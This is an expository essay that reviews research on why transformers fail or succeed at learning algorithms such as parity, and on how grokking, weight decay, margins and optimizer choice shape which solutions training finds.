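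*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi et al., 2026) proves that random transformers always have some strings of sensitivity 0 once the input is long enough. Attention takes averages, so changing one bit out of N shifts the result at the final position by only about 1/N. A shift that small can flip a confident answer only if a later step magnifies it. Layer normalization can magnify it because it divides a vector by the spread of its entries, and that spread may be close to zero. But for any given string, the weights that make the entries so nearly equal fill only a tiny volume of parameter space, which shrinks quickly as N grows.

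For a transformer with L layers and vectors of D entries, with weights drawn uniformly from a bounded region, the theorem gives at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity 0, with probability 1, at every sufficiently large length N. With two layers and 33 entries that is N³, or a billion strings of length 1,000. Parity has no such strings. It follows that the weight settings that compute parity at arbitrarily long lengths, with scores that stay a fixed margin away from zero, have no volume at all. The same goes for FIRST and for the parity of any fixed set of bits. Majority has far more insensitive strings than the theorem demands, so the theorem doesn't exclude it.

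Most functions are sensitive, so this isn't simply because insensitive functions are more common. If you choose each of a function's outputs by coin toss, the function has one input string of sensitivity 0 on average, and about 37% of such functions have none.

Kövér and colleagues call the excluded functions provably unlearnable, but their proof is about randomly drawn weights, and gradient descent can reach sets of zero volume. In the two-weight network, for example, it always ends on the line of perfect fits, which has no area. Kövér and colleagues argue that training resembles a Bayesian learner, which reweights random weight settings by how well they fit and so can never favor a set of zero volume. They accept that the resemblance is inexact.

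In the paper's own experiments, transformers reliably learned FIRST at moderate lengths but failed to learn parity. FIRST is about as easy as a function can be by the leap measure. The theorem excludes both functions in the same way, so it can't be the whole reason parity was hard at those lengths.

The theorem also assumes that layer normalization may divide by something arbitrarily small. Engineers prevent this by adding a constant ε, often around 10⁻⁵, to the variance. Kövér and colleagues show that with ε, bounded weights cannot keep a fixed margin at all input lengths for any function whose answer ever changes. That would be a failure of expressivity. But each layer can still magnify a change more than 300-fold, and the proof uses that factor twice per layer, so even with two layers it rules nothing out until the input is some constant times ten billion bits long.

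*Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin, 2024) shows that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs, a slight change to its weights ruins the answers. Gradient descent therefore has to find a very small region of weights, though the result doesn't prove that it must fail.

### How much of the error gets past the output layer

A language model's output layer has to score every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, using a vector that has far fewer entries, typically a few thousand. If h is that vector, with D entries, and V is the size of the vocabulary, then the scores are Wh, where W is a table of V × D weights. During training, the loss gives a gradient g with one entry per score. The layers below receive only

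Wᵀg

which has D entries. Any part of g that is perpendicular to all the columns of W contributes nothing to it.

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured the lost part of g in five families of language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Its length was 95% to 99% of the length of g. The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to that of g. The surviving part therefore has 14% to 31% of the length of g, which is more than the 1% to 5% that simple subtraction would give but still a lot of compression.

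To show that it can do harm, Godey and Artzi invented a trivial language called SpamLang. Each sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol to the end, so the model only has to copy the symbol it has just seen. The model can express this solution. If each symbol has its own direction and the final vector points in the direction of the current symbol, a long enough vector brings the probability of the right symbol arbitrarily close to 1. In principle, this works even in two dimensions.

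They trained a transformer with D = 576 and 106 million weights, not counting the embeddings (the tables that translate between tokens and vectors). Each run used 41 million tokens, with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Models with small vocabularies trained well with most step sizes. Learning got harder as the vocabulary grew, and at the largest size the model didn't converge properly with any step size they tried. When they gave the trained models a symbol to continue, the model with 16,384 symbols repeated it, while the one with 131,072 soon switched to other symbols.

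Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, points to a simpler explanation, that the runs with large vocabularies had too few independent examples of each symbol. A sequence of 64 identical symbols adds 64 terms to the loss but is only one independent example. The runs had 640,000 sequences, an average of 625 per symbol for the smallest vocabulary and 4.9 for the largest, where chance would leave about a thousand symbols unseen. Godey and Artzi's figure of roughly 300 appearances per symbol counts all the repeats within each sequence.

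Murugan tested this in a very small model that had to learn a fixed, shuffled pairing of symbols. Every symbol appeared 128 times. Accuracy was 100% when those appearances came from 128 separate sequences, but 26.6% when they came from two sequences of 64. This result means that SpamLang can't separate lost gradient from lack of data. It doesn't fully account for SpamLang, though, because a shuffled pairing has to be memorized symbol by symbol, while a transformer could in principle learn copying as one general rule.

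In a larger experiment, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about two billion weights on 11 billion tokens. All eight had the same layers and a vocabulary of 49,152, but the bottleneck in the output layer ranged from 32 to 4,096 dimensions. The model with the widest bottleneck reached the narrowest model's final loss after 700 million tokens, about 16 times fewer. This experiment has a different confound, because a narrow output layer also restricts the predictions a model can make, so the slowdown may not come from the gradient.

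Murugan separated the two effects in a model about a thousandth of that size. Halving the number of dimensions in the output layer raised the loss by 0.180. Halving only the dimensions of the signal sent back, while leaving the predictions alone, raised it by 0.059, so the backward path accounted for about a third of the increase in this test. The part of g that never reaches the lower layers still trains the output layer. When Murugan removed it from that layer's updates in a smaller model, the loss rose by 0.63.

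A follow-up by Godey and Artzi, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), added a component that predicts the next token by pointing at an earlier position in the text. This gives the gradient a second path into the model, one that avoids the output layer. At 1.7 billion weights, ordinary transformers with the component reached the final loss of those without it 1.25 times faster. For models whose attention covers only the last 256 tokens, the speedup was twofold, although there the component also gives them access to text they couldn't otherwise see. The models got better at predicting tokens they didn't copy, too.

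Godey and Artzi attribute most of the gain to the bottleneck. But the new component also changes how the model makes its predictions, and Murugan's attempts to send extra gradient to the lower layers of an unchanged model brought no reliable improvement. The compression is real, but I'd want a cleaner experiment before concluding that it causes a transformer to fail on a simple algorithm.

### Attention has to wait for the output layer

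Even when the gradient gets through, it may carry no information yet. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, study a task that shows this clearly. The model must decide whether a word contains a particular symbol, s, from an alphabet of d symbols. It isn't told which symbol s is.

Their transformer has a single attention layer. Let γ_i be the share of attention that goes to symbol i in a given word, and β_i the output weight for that symbol. The prediction is

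β₁γ₁ + β₂γ₂ + … + β_dγ_d − 1

with +1 for yes and −1 for no. A good solution sets β_s to 2 and the other output weights to 0, and gives s nearly all the attention whenever it occurs. The prediction is then close to 2 − 1 = 1 if s is there, and exactly −1 if it isn't.

Now take the slope of the prediction with respect to the attention score of symbol i. It is

γ_i · (β_i − average β)

where the average is weighted by attention. If all the output weights are equal, the bracket is zero for every symbol. Moving attention around makes no difference, so the attention scores get no gradient. The output weights don't have this problem. Words that contain s are always positive examples, so even when attention is spread evenly, the first step raises β_s above the others. From then on, attention has a reason to favor s.

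Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that the order in which the layers are trained matters. Training learns the task for every choice of s if it takes one step on the output weights, then one on attention, and then continues on the output weights. If training starts with one attention step from evenly spread attention and then updates only the output weights, the error stays above a fixed level for at least one choice of s, however long training continues. Training either layer alone fails in the same sense. Many attention heads (separate attention units running in parallel) can make up for frozen attention, because with d heads each one can attend to a different symbol. A number of heads well below √d isn't enough if the output weights are of moderate size.

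They also ran these schedules on other tasks. In "even pairs", the model checks whether the combinations ab and ba occur an even number of times in total. In the in-context task, it predicts the next symbol from what followed the current symbol earlier in the text. The table gives test accuracy averaged over 50 runs.

| Training schedule | Symbol occurs | Even pairs | In-context prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
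| Both layers together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| One attention step, then output | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| One output step, one attention step, then output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ordinary training (the top row) learned this task and the other three that Han and Ghoshdastidar tried. In one run on the first task, attention began to move at about step 31 and had nearly settled by step 127. So in these small models, the dependence on the output layer only delays learning. It makes training fail when someone freezes one of the layers, as some lightweight fine-tuning methods do.

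The task of detecting whether two hidden symbols both occur didn't follow the pattern. The model used four heads, and training attention alone did about as well as the output-first schedule (0.94 against 0.93). With several heads and random output weights, some head probably favors one of the right symbols from the start.

### Algorithms that training provably reaches

There are also guarantees in the other direction. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, consider targets of the form

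f(X) = σ(V X S)

The columns of X are the vectors at the D input positions. For each output, the table S selects K positions and averages their vectors. V then applies the same linear map to each average, and σ either leaves the result unchanged or shrinks its negative values. This covers, for example, both a layer of an image-recognition network that averages neighboring patches and the task of picking out a few fixed positions in a sequence.

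Gradient descent on a one-layer transformer, starting with all trainable weights at zero, provably recovers both V and S, so the trained network has the same parts as the target as well as matching its outputs. The excess error after T steps of size η is proportional to KD⁴/(ηT), and a matching lower bound shows that it can't fall any faster. The proof also requires smaller steps for longer inputs. Together, these effects mean that doubling the input length multiplies the number of steps needed by about 90, even with the largest steps the proof allows.

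The theorem assumes that inputs are normally distributed and that attention depends only on the tokens' positions, not their content. In a test on images of handwritten digits, which aren't normally distributed, the model still learned nearly the right linear map. Its attention pattern was wrong only for patches along the edges of the image. These patches are almost always blank, so the model can learn little from them, as Zhang and colleagues note.

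Another approach uses C-RASP, a small programming language in which every operation corresponds to something a transformer can do. A program can count how many positions so far satisfy some condition, add and compare counts, and combine yes-or-no results. For instance, a program that checks whether brackets balance counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position and marks any position where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. It accepts the string if the two totals are equal at the end and no position is marked. For "())(" both totals are 2, but the program rejects the string because the third position is marked, with two closing brackets and one opening bracket by that point.

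Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, work out how many examples a transformer needs to learn such a program. Suppose that each weight can take one of Q values, and that M weights have to take particular values for the network to contain the program. A random network then contains it with probability at least Q^(−M). If the learner draws random networks until one fits all the training data, it will, with probability at least 1 − δ, have an error rate below ε given

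(M log Q + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε

examples. M grows in proportion to the number of layers times their width, while the total number of weights grows with the square of the width. The weights that the program doesn't use can mostly take any value, so they don't add to the bill.

The bracket program needs seven layers. With a width of 64, 256 possible values per weight and the theorem's unspecified constant set to zero, M is about 43,500, and reaching a 5% error rate takes around five million examples. That is a lot for balanced brackets, but feasible. The number of random draws is infeasible, because the proof only guarantees a fitting network after something like 256^43,500 of them, a number with more than 100,000 digits. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues showed that the data would be sufficient, but left open whether gradient descent finds the program in a reasonable number of steps.

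### The same network with a different teacher

The most direct way to test whether a network fails because it lacks capacity or because training can't find the solution is to keep the network and the final task fixed and change only what it is trained on along the way. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu et al., 2024) ran this test on the parity of 6 unknown bits out of 100, for which there are about 1.2 billion candidate subsets.

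Distillation means training a network, the student, on the outputs of another network, the teacher. Here both had one hidden layer, with 50,000 units in the teacher and 100 in the student. The teacher's accuracy stayed near chance for about 9.7 million steps, then rose to 100% by about 10.8 million. Panigrahi and colleagues saved copies of the teacher, or checkpoints, at the beginning, middle and end of this rise. They trained each student on one checkpoint for a million steps and then on the finished teacher. Only the students that started with the middle checkpoint, from step 10.2 million, reached 100% accuracy.

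That checkpoint makes more mistakes than the finished teacher, and those mistakes help the student. Parity doesn't correlate with any single bit, so a perfect teacher's outputs give the student no more information than the correct labels. While a teacher is still learning parity, its outputs correlate with each of the six relevant bits separately, and much less with the other 94. This lowers the leap of the student's target from 6 to 1. The early checkpoint hasn't developed these correlations yet, and the late one has lost them.

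Distillation also often helps because a teacher's probabilities contain more information than the right answer alone. Panigrahi and colleagues ruled out this explanation for their results by sharpening the teacher's outputs until each probability was close to 0 or 1.

They also proved a gain in the number of examples, for a simplified two-stage training procedure with large batches. For parity on k out of d bits, a student that learns first from an intermediate checkpoint needs on the order of

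2^k · d² / ε²

examples to reach a loss of ε, leaving out smaller terms. Learning from the labels takes at least about d^(k−1), and the finished teacher is no better once it is accurate enough that its remaining errors give nothing away. For d = 100 and k = 6, the dependence on d falls from 10¹⁰ to 10⁴. The student identifies the relevant bits from only about k² examples, times a logarithm.

So the small network could hold the solution all along, but it lacked a way to find the right bits. The large teacher had already done that search during its ten million steps. The search is easier for a wide network because each hidden unit is effectively another attempt at finding the bits. Extra attention heads had the same effect in transformers, and students with four heads learned faster from teachers with 32.

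The method also helped on text. Panigrahi and colleagues trained transformers to fill in missing words, first in sentences from an artificial grammar and then in Wikipedia articles and books. For the grammar, the best single checkpoint for teaching a student came midway through the teacher's steepest improvement, when its guesses relied most on the few words next to the gap. Students that learned from a series of checkpoints became more accurate than those that learned from the finished teacher. Nobody knows the full list of easier subtasks in English, so the explanation for English rests on an analogy with parity.

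### Showing the steps

Intermediate results in the training data can take the place of a half-trained teacher. To compute the parity of ten bits out of a hundred, the network could learn to write down the product of the first two relevant bits, then the product of that result and the third, and so on. At each step it only has to find the right pair among the inputs and its earlier results. The nine steps have about 48,000 candidate pairs in total, compared with 1.7 × 10¹³ candidate subsets when the data contains only the final answer. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2023) that gradient descent on a recurrent network can learn parity efficiently from such data.

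This comparison is less clean than progressive distillation because the network ends up running a different solution. It now generates nine tokens instead of one, which raises its execution cost, and the written results let it perform more sequential steps than its layers provide. A success could come from either the better training signal or the extra computation.

Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber separated what a transformer's weights can hold from what training finds in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). They trained GPT-2 Small, a small language model, to multiply with all the working written out, then removed the written steps from the training data a few at a time until only the answer was left. The resulting model multiplied two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy, while standard training on questions and answers didn't get past four digits. The final model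 writes no working, so its layers must have been able to do the whole computation from the beginning.

### Shallow students and lottery tickets

The idea that training can waste a network's capacity is older than transformers. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014), Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana compared networks that identify speech sounds. A network with one hidden layer and about 12 million weights had an error rate of 23.1% when it learned from the labels, and a deeper network of about the same size had an error rate of 21.9%. They then trained a shallow network, also of about the same size, to reproduce the raw scores of a group of much stronger networks, and its error rate was 21.6%.

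A shallow network could evidently hold a function at least as good as the deeper one's, even though training on labels hadn't found it, so the first gap didn't show that the network was too shallow. Unlike in the parity experiment, the teacher's scores contained more information than the labels, so the improvement is little evidence of which part of the training signal was missing. The result also doesn't hold everywhere. Gregor Urban, Caruana and others found in 2017 that for recognizing objects in images, students with too few convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filter across the whole image) couldn't match a deep teacher with a similar number of weights. Those students may have been unable to represent a function as good as the teacher's, or training may again have failed to find it.

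In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained a network, deleted the connections with the smallest weights, and reset the remaining weights to their starting values, usually repeating this over several rounds. On small image tasks, the remaining network was often less than a fifth the size of the original, and it trained to the same accuracy at least as quickly. With new random starting weights, the same small network learned more slowly and ended up less accurate.

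The small network's capacity was the same in both cases, so the starting weights made the difference. Finding good ones required training the large network first, much as the small parity student needed a large teacher. How much the starting weights matter also depends on how the network is trained. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Zhuang Liu et al., 2019) reported that with a larger, better-tuned step size, the original starting weights gave no advantage over fresh random ones. For larger networks, Frankle and his coauthors later found that resetting the weights to their initial values didn't work, and that they had to use the values from shortly after training began.

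## Does training favour solutions with small weights?

The usual training objective for a classifier has two parts:

loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) · ‖w‖²

Cross-entropy is the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. The network computes a score for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With two possible answers, if the correct one scores higher by m, the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−m)). When m is 2, this is 0.127, and doubling both scores lowers it to 0.018. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so scaling up the scores keeps lowering it even when every training answer is right.

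The easiest way to get larger scores is to increase the weights, but this also increases weight decay, the second part of the loss. Training settles where a further increase in the weights would raise weight decay by as much as it lowers cross-entropy.

Suppose one circuit gives a lead of 2 for each unit of weight norm and another gives a lead of 1. To reach a lead of 6, the first needs a norm of 3 and the second needs a norm of 6. The penalty grows with the square of the norm, so the second circuit's penalty is four times as large. If both circuits get the training answers right, the network can lower its loss by strengthening the first and weakening the second.

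### An explanation of grokking

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, used this contest to explain why a network that has memorized its training data can later start to generalize. In their explanation, the network must be able to form both a memorizing circuit and one that also works on unseen inputs. The generalizing circuit must be more efficient, meaning it produces the same scores with a smaller weight norm, but gradient descent must learn it more slowly. The network then learns the memorizing circuit first. Once the generalizing circuit has formed, weight decay shifts weight norm to it from the memorizing one.

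"Efficient" has nothing to do with speed here, since a forward pass costs the same whichever circuit supplies the answer.

Varma and colleagues tested the ingredients in a simulation where each circuit is a fixed lookup table with an adjustable strength. The generalizing table is right on all inputs, while the memorizing table is right on the training inputs and wrong with high confidence on the test inputs. Each strength is the product of two numbers. The gradient for each number is proportional to the other, so a circuit with a very small starting number grows slowly. The memorizing circuit always started at 1 and needed a norm of 2 to produce a standard output.

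| Version | Norm the generalizing circuit needs | Its starting number | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 0.005 | Falls late |
| Generalizing circuit less efficient | 4 | 0.005 | Stays high |
| Both circuits equally fast to learn | 1 | 1 | Falls along with the training loss |

In the first version, the generalizing circuit grew noticeably only after about 2,500 steps. It then replaced most of the memorizing circuit, and the total norm fell.

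How complete the replacement is depends on how quickly scores grow with the weights. Suppose that multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its scores by c^κ. Varma and colleagues prove that if κ is 2 or more, the lowest loss gives all the strength to the most efficient circuit. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to

P^(−2κ/(2−κ))

where P is the norm it needs for a standard output. The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3, so at the lowest loss the circuit that needs half the norm has eight times the strength. The theorem assumes that the circuits give identical scores on the training data.

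### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues argue that the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one only when there is enough data. A memorizing circuit has to store something extra for nearly every new example, so the norm it needs for a given score grows with the dataset. A generalizing circuit already gets new examples right, so its norm doesn't need to grow. The memorizing circuit should therefore be more efficient on very small datasets and the generalizing circuit on large ones, with a critical dataset size in between.

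They tested this on adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113, a task with 12,769 possible pairs. To study memorization alone, they trained one-layer transformers on random labels, which have no rule to find. To study generalization, they used large datasets and kept only networks in which the trigonometric method produced over 95% of the size of the scores. The norm needed for a given score rose with dataset size in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the generalizing ones. It also varied a lot between random starts, and in some runs memorization was more efficient.

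The strength of weight decay should not affect the critical size, because α multiplies the penalty on both circuits and drops out of the comparison. It should only change how long the switch takes. This prediction is useful because one might have guessed that stronger decay would let a network generalize from less data.

The theory also predicts that grokking can be reversed. If a network has learned the general method and then continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorizing needs smaller weights than the general method does. Varma and colleagues took networks trained on all the pairs and continued training them on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other pairs collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%, which they call ungrokking. This differs from the forgetting that often occurs when networks learn a new task, because these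 networks saw no new examples. The transition was sharp, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The transition point was also independent of weight decay on most of the nine other tasks they tried.

When the dataset is close to the critical size, both circuits might contribute to the network's output and give middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. Semi-grokking was hard to produce. Of the 200 networks they trained, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, at least 6 clearly ended in this state, and others stayed in it temporarily. One network trained on 1,532 pairs reached about 55% test accuracy after 8 million passes through its data and stayed there for 10 million more. Then its weight norm dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that it had learned a more efficient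 version of the general method.

Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than ungrokking because the theory allows it but doesn't require it. The two experiments also give different critical sizes. Networks that started from the general solution reached about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while one that started from random weights needed about 2,000. If only efficiency mattered, the starting point would make no difference. Varma and colleagues accept that a single critical size is an oversimplification because training also affects which circuits the network finds.

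### What the norm does to the timing

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates the late switch with a network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The network starts at the weights (−1, 1) and learns from a single sum, 1 + 1 = 2. Without weight decay, training would increase both weights equally until they reached (0, 2), which fits the example but gives 2 as the answer to 3 + 1. With weight decay, the network almost fits the example after about ten steps. Its weights then move along the line of perfect fits for a few hundred steps until they are close to (1, 1), the point on that line with the smallest norm, where the network adds correctly.

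How long the slide takes depends on the training settings. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, prove that for small penalties the delay is inversely proportional to the step size times the penalty strength, so halving either one doubles the delay. But the penalty can be too strong for the network to learn anything. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a network of about 12,000 weights to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 10. It found grokking in 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% at a strength of 0.1, and none at 1.0.

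Some researchers went further and proposed that grokking happens when the norm falls to a particular value. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of equal width but different designs grokked at similar weight norms, with a spread of about 15%. This can't establish that the norm caused grokking, because the networks may have learned the general method first and then been able to reduce their weights.

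Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, recorded the weight norm at which freely trained networks grokked. They then trained new networks from scratch, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a fixed multiple ρ of that value. The networks grokked at every ρ between 0.85 and 1.15, in a time proportional to about e^(7.5ρ), so raising ρ by 0.1 roughly doubled the time. A single rescaling partway through training made little difference because the norm soon returned to its usual course.

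So grokking doesn't require the weight norm to reach a threshold. This fits the circuit account reasonably well, since training can still lower the loss at a fixed total norm by shifting norm from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one.

Alternatively, the norm may matter because it determines how far each step turns the weight vector. A sideways step of length 0.1 turns a vector of length 1 by about 6 degrees and a vector of length 10 by about 0.6 degrees. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) argues that this effective step size drives grokking, and reports fast, reliable generalization in networks whose norm was held constant. The effective step size probably explains part of the delay, but in Truong and colleagues' experiments, changing the step size altered the time to grok only about twofold, while changing the norm altered it about nineteenfold.

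Separate evidence supports the claim that the generalizing circuit is slower to learn. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured how long networks of different sizes took to memorize random data and how long they took to generalize, then fitted a curve to each. The point where the curves cross predicts the model size at which generalization starts to lag consistently behind memorization. If a network can't memorize faster than it generalizes, its generalization won't be delayed, however efficient its final solution is.

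### Grokking while the weights grow

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay, because grokking sometimes happens without it. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), for example, networks trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay learned to generalize while their weight norm rose continuously.

Notsawo and colleagues produced grokking on addition with remainders using two penalties other than weight decay. One penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero. The other pushes weight matrices towards low rank, where rank is the number of independent patterns that a matrix's rows combine. With the absolute-value penalty, the ordinary weight norm rose as the network generalized. In a simpler task, recovering a list of mostly zero numbers from a few measurements, the absolute-value penalty led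 to the right answer and weight decay alone did not. A penalty therefore helps if it favours some property of the general solution, which need not be small weights.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation of what weight decay does. After a network has fitted its training data, most of the gradient points along the existing weights, so each step mainly makes the network's output scores larger without changing any answer. In the common 32-bit number format, adding much less than a ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1 because of rounding. Once the correct answer's score is about 17 higher than the others, the other terms in the softmax are lost to rounding, the computed loss is exactly zero, and learning stops. Weight decay prevents this by limiting how large the scores grow.

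They tested the idea by replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. Networks that had been stuck at chance on unseen pairs then grokked without weight decay, and their norm increased substantially. In a second experiment, they removed the part of each gradient that points along the weights. These networks generalized almost at once, without going through a memorizing phase first.

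These results show that grokking doesn't need weight decay or a shrinking norm. They are weaker evidence against the claim about efficiency, which concerns the norm needed for a given score. If the scores grow faster than expected from the increase in the norm, a network can become more efficient while its weights get larger. Rounding errors explain why learning stops, but not why a network that already generalizes should go back to memorizing when someone removes training examples. Repeating the ungrokking experiment with the modified softmax and no weight decay would be an informative test.

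### Margins in classification

Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may favor efficient circuits even without a penalty. There is a theorem to this effect for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks, a common type, are homogeneous if they have no bias terms, and L is then the number of layers.

Suppose each training example has a label y of +1 or −1, and the network f is right when its output has the same sign. The normalized margin is

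γ(w) = min over training examples of y · f(x; w/‖w‖)

The normalized margin is the output on the least certain example after rescaling the weights to norm 1. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) proved that a smoothed version of this margin keeps rising once the training loss is low enough. In the limit, the direction of the weights meets the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin, but the margin may not be the largest possible.

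Maximizing the margin is equivalent to finding the smallest weights that give every training example an output with the right sign and a magnitude of at least 1. So training can favour weights that are small relative to the outputs they produce, even while their norm grows without limit.

We can see this in the two-weight network that learned from the input (1, 2) if we make it a classifier by replacing the answer 5 with the label +1. Each gradient step adds a small multiple of (1, 2) to the weights. Starting from (0, 0), the weights move in that direction forever. Starting from (5, 0), the weights never moved with squared error, but with cross-entropy they keep moving even though the classifier is already right, and their direction slowly turns towards (1, 2).

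The direction turns extremely slowly because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the score grows. With a step size of 1, getting from (5, 0) to (6, 2) takes about 4,400 steps, and getting to (10, 10) takes about 2 trillion. Even at (10, 10), the direction is well short of (1, 2). In a 32-bit softmax, rounding would stop training at around (7.4, 4.8). The theorem describes the limit that training approaches, and a real run may end long before the direction stops depending on the starting point.

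### Each optimizer has its own norm

The margin also depends on how one measures the size of the weights. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) identifies which measure corresponds to which optimizer. Plain gradient descent corresponds to the ordinary Euclidean norm. Adam, the most widely used optimizer for large models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, and corresponds to the largest absolute value of any single weight. Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole, corresponds to the largest factor by which any of the matrices can stretch a vector.

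In the two-weight classifier, Adam moves both weights by the same amount at each step. Starting from (0, 0), it heads along (1, 1), while gradient descent heads along (1, 2). For the new input (3, −2), weights of (1, 1) give +1 and weights of (1, 2) give −1, so the two trained classifiers label it differently even though they were trained on the same example.

Gronich and Vardi checked their theory by training small networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. As predicted, gradient descent achieved the largest margin under the ordinary norm, and Muon did under its own norm. Adam and a close relative had the largest margins when size was measured by the largest weight. The proofs assume smooth networks, a shrinking step size and weights that settle into a fixed direction. They also leave out a small constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. An earlier analysis that kept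 the constant found that Adam eventually maximizes the margin under the ordinary norm, because the gradients become smaller than the constant. Gronich and Vardi argue that real training stops long before the gradients get that small.

### A case where every norm grows

For some models, no choice of norm works. Matrix completion is the task of filling in the missing entries of a table of numbers. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, studied a 2-by-2 table with three known entries:

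- top right: 1
- bottom left: 1
- bottom right: 0

The top left entry, w, is missing. Any value of w fits the data, and w = 0 gives the smallest matrix under all the usual norms.

The network represents the table as a product of two or more matrices. Gradient descent trains them on the squared error of the three known entries, starting close to zero and without weight decay. The outcome depends on the determinant, which for a 2-by-2 matrix is the top left entry times the bottom right, minus the product of the other two. A perfect fit has determinant w × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. But Razin and Cohen prove that if the determinant starts positive, gradient descent in very small steps keeps it positive.

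The network can therefore approach a perfect fit but never reach it. Suppose the entries that should be 1 already equal 1 and the bottom right entry has fallen to 0.01. For the determinant to stay positive, w must be more than 100. When that entry falls to 0.001, w must be more than 1,000. As the error goes to zero, w goes to infinity, and so does every norm of the matrix. The norm of the trained weights also goes to infinity, since small factors can't have a large product.

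Meanwhile, the matrix gets closer to rank 1, so training here favours low rank over small weights. At w = 0, the matrix stretches vectors by a factor of 1 in every direction. At w = 100, it stretches them by about 100 in one direction and by about 0.01 in the perpendicular one, so a single pattern accounts for nearly all of the matrix.

With common random starting weights, the determinant is positive half the time, and the theorem doesn't cover the other half. The argument still works if the known entry in the corner isn't exactly zero. If it is 0.1, for example, w must be at least 10 in the limit, and at w = 10 the matrix has rank 1. Adding weight decay would keep w finite, because the penalty on the factors grows with w.

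These networks are linear, so they can't represent most functions of interest. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (Razin, 2024) finds a similar bias towards low rank in certain nonlinear networks, using versions of rank for arrays with more than two dimensions. Low rank is closer to a short description than to small weights. An arbitrary 100-by-100 matrix has 10,000 free numbers, while one of rank 1 has only 199, which can be any size.

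### Equal norms, different networks

Two trained networks can also have nearly the same norm and still differ in ways that matter. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition with remainders after division by 31 and counted how many of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer did substantial work. If a_j is the size of the weights leading out of neuron j, their effective count is

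(a₁ + a₂ + … + a₂₅₆)² / (a₁² + a₂² + … + a₂₅₆²)

If 100 neurons have equal outgoing weights and the rest have none, the effective number of neurons is 100. Networks trained with Adam and weight decay had an effective number of about 154. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients to be equally large for every neuron, it rose to about 254. The total weight norm changed by only a few percent, and both kinds of network used the trigonometric method. Test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

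The difference arose because, in these runs, the weight-decay penalty was part of the gradient that Adam rescales. When a neuron's error gradient was very small, the penalty made up most of the total, and Adam enlarged it to a full-sized step towards zero. A large error gradient could outweigh the penalty. Of eight standard optimizers, only Nero, which rescales each neuron's gradient separately, distributed the computation across nearly the whole layer.

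The spread-out networks were more robust when Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random. The concentrated networks could lose more of their least important neurons. They also learned subtraction about twice as fast afterwards, largely by using neurons that had hardly been active before.

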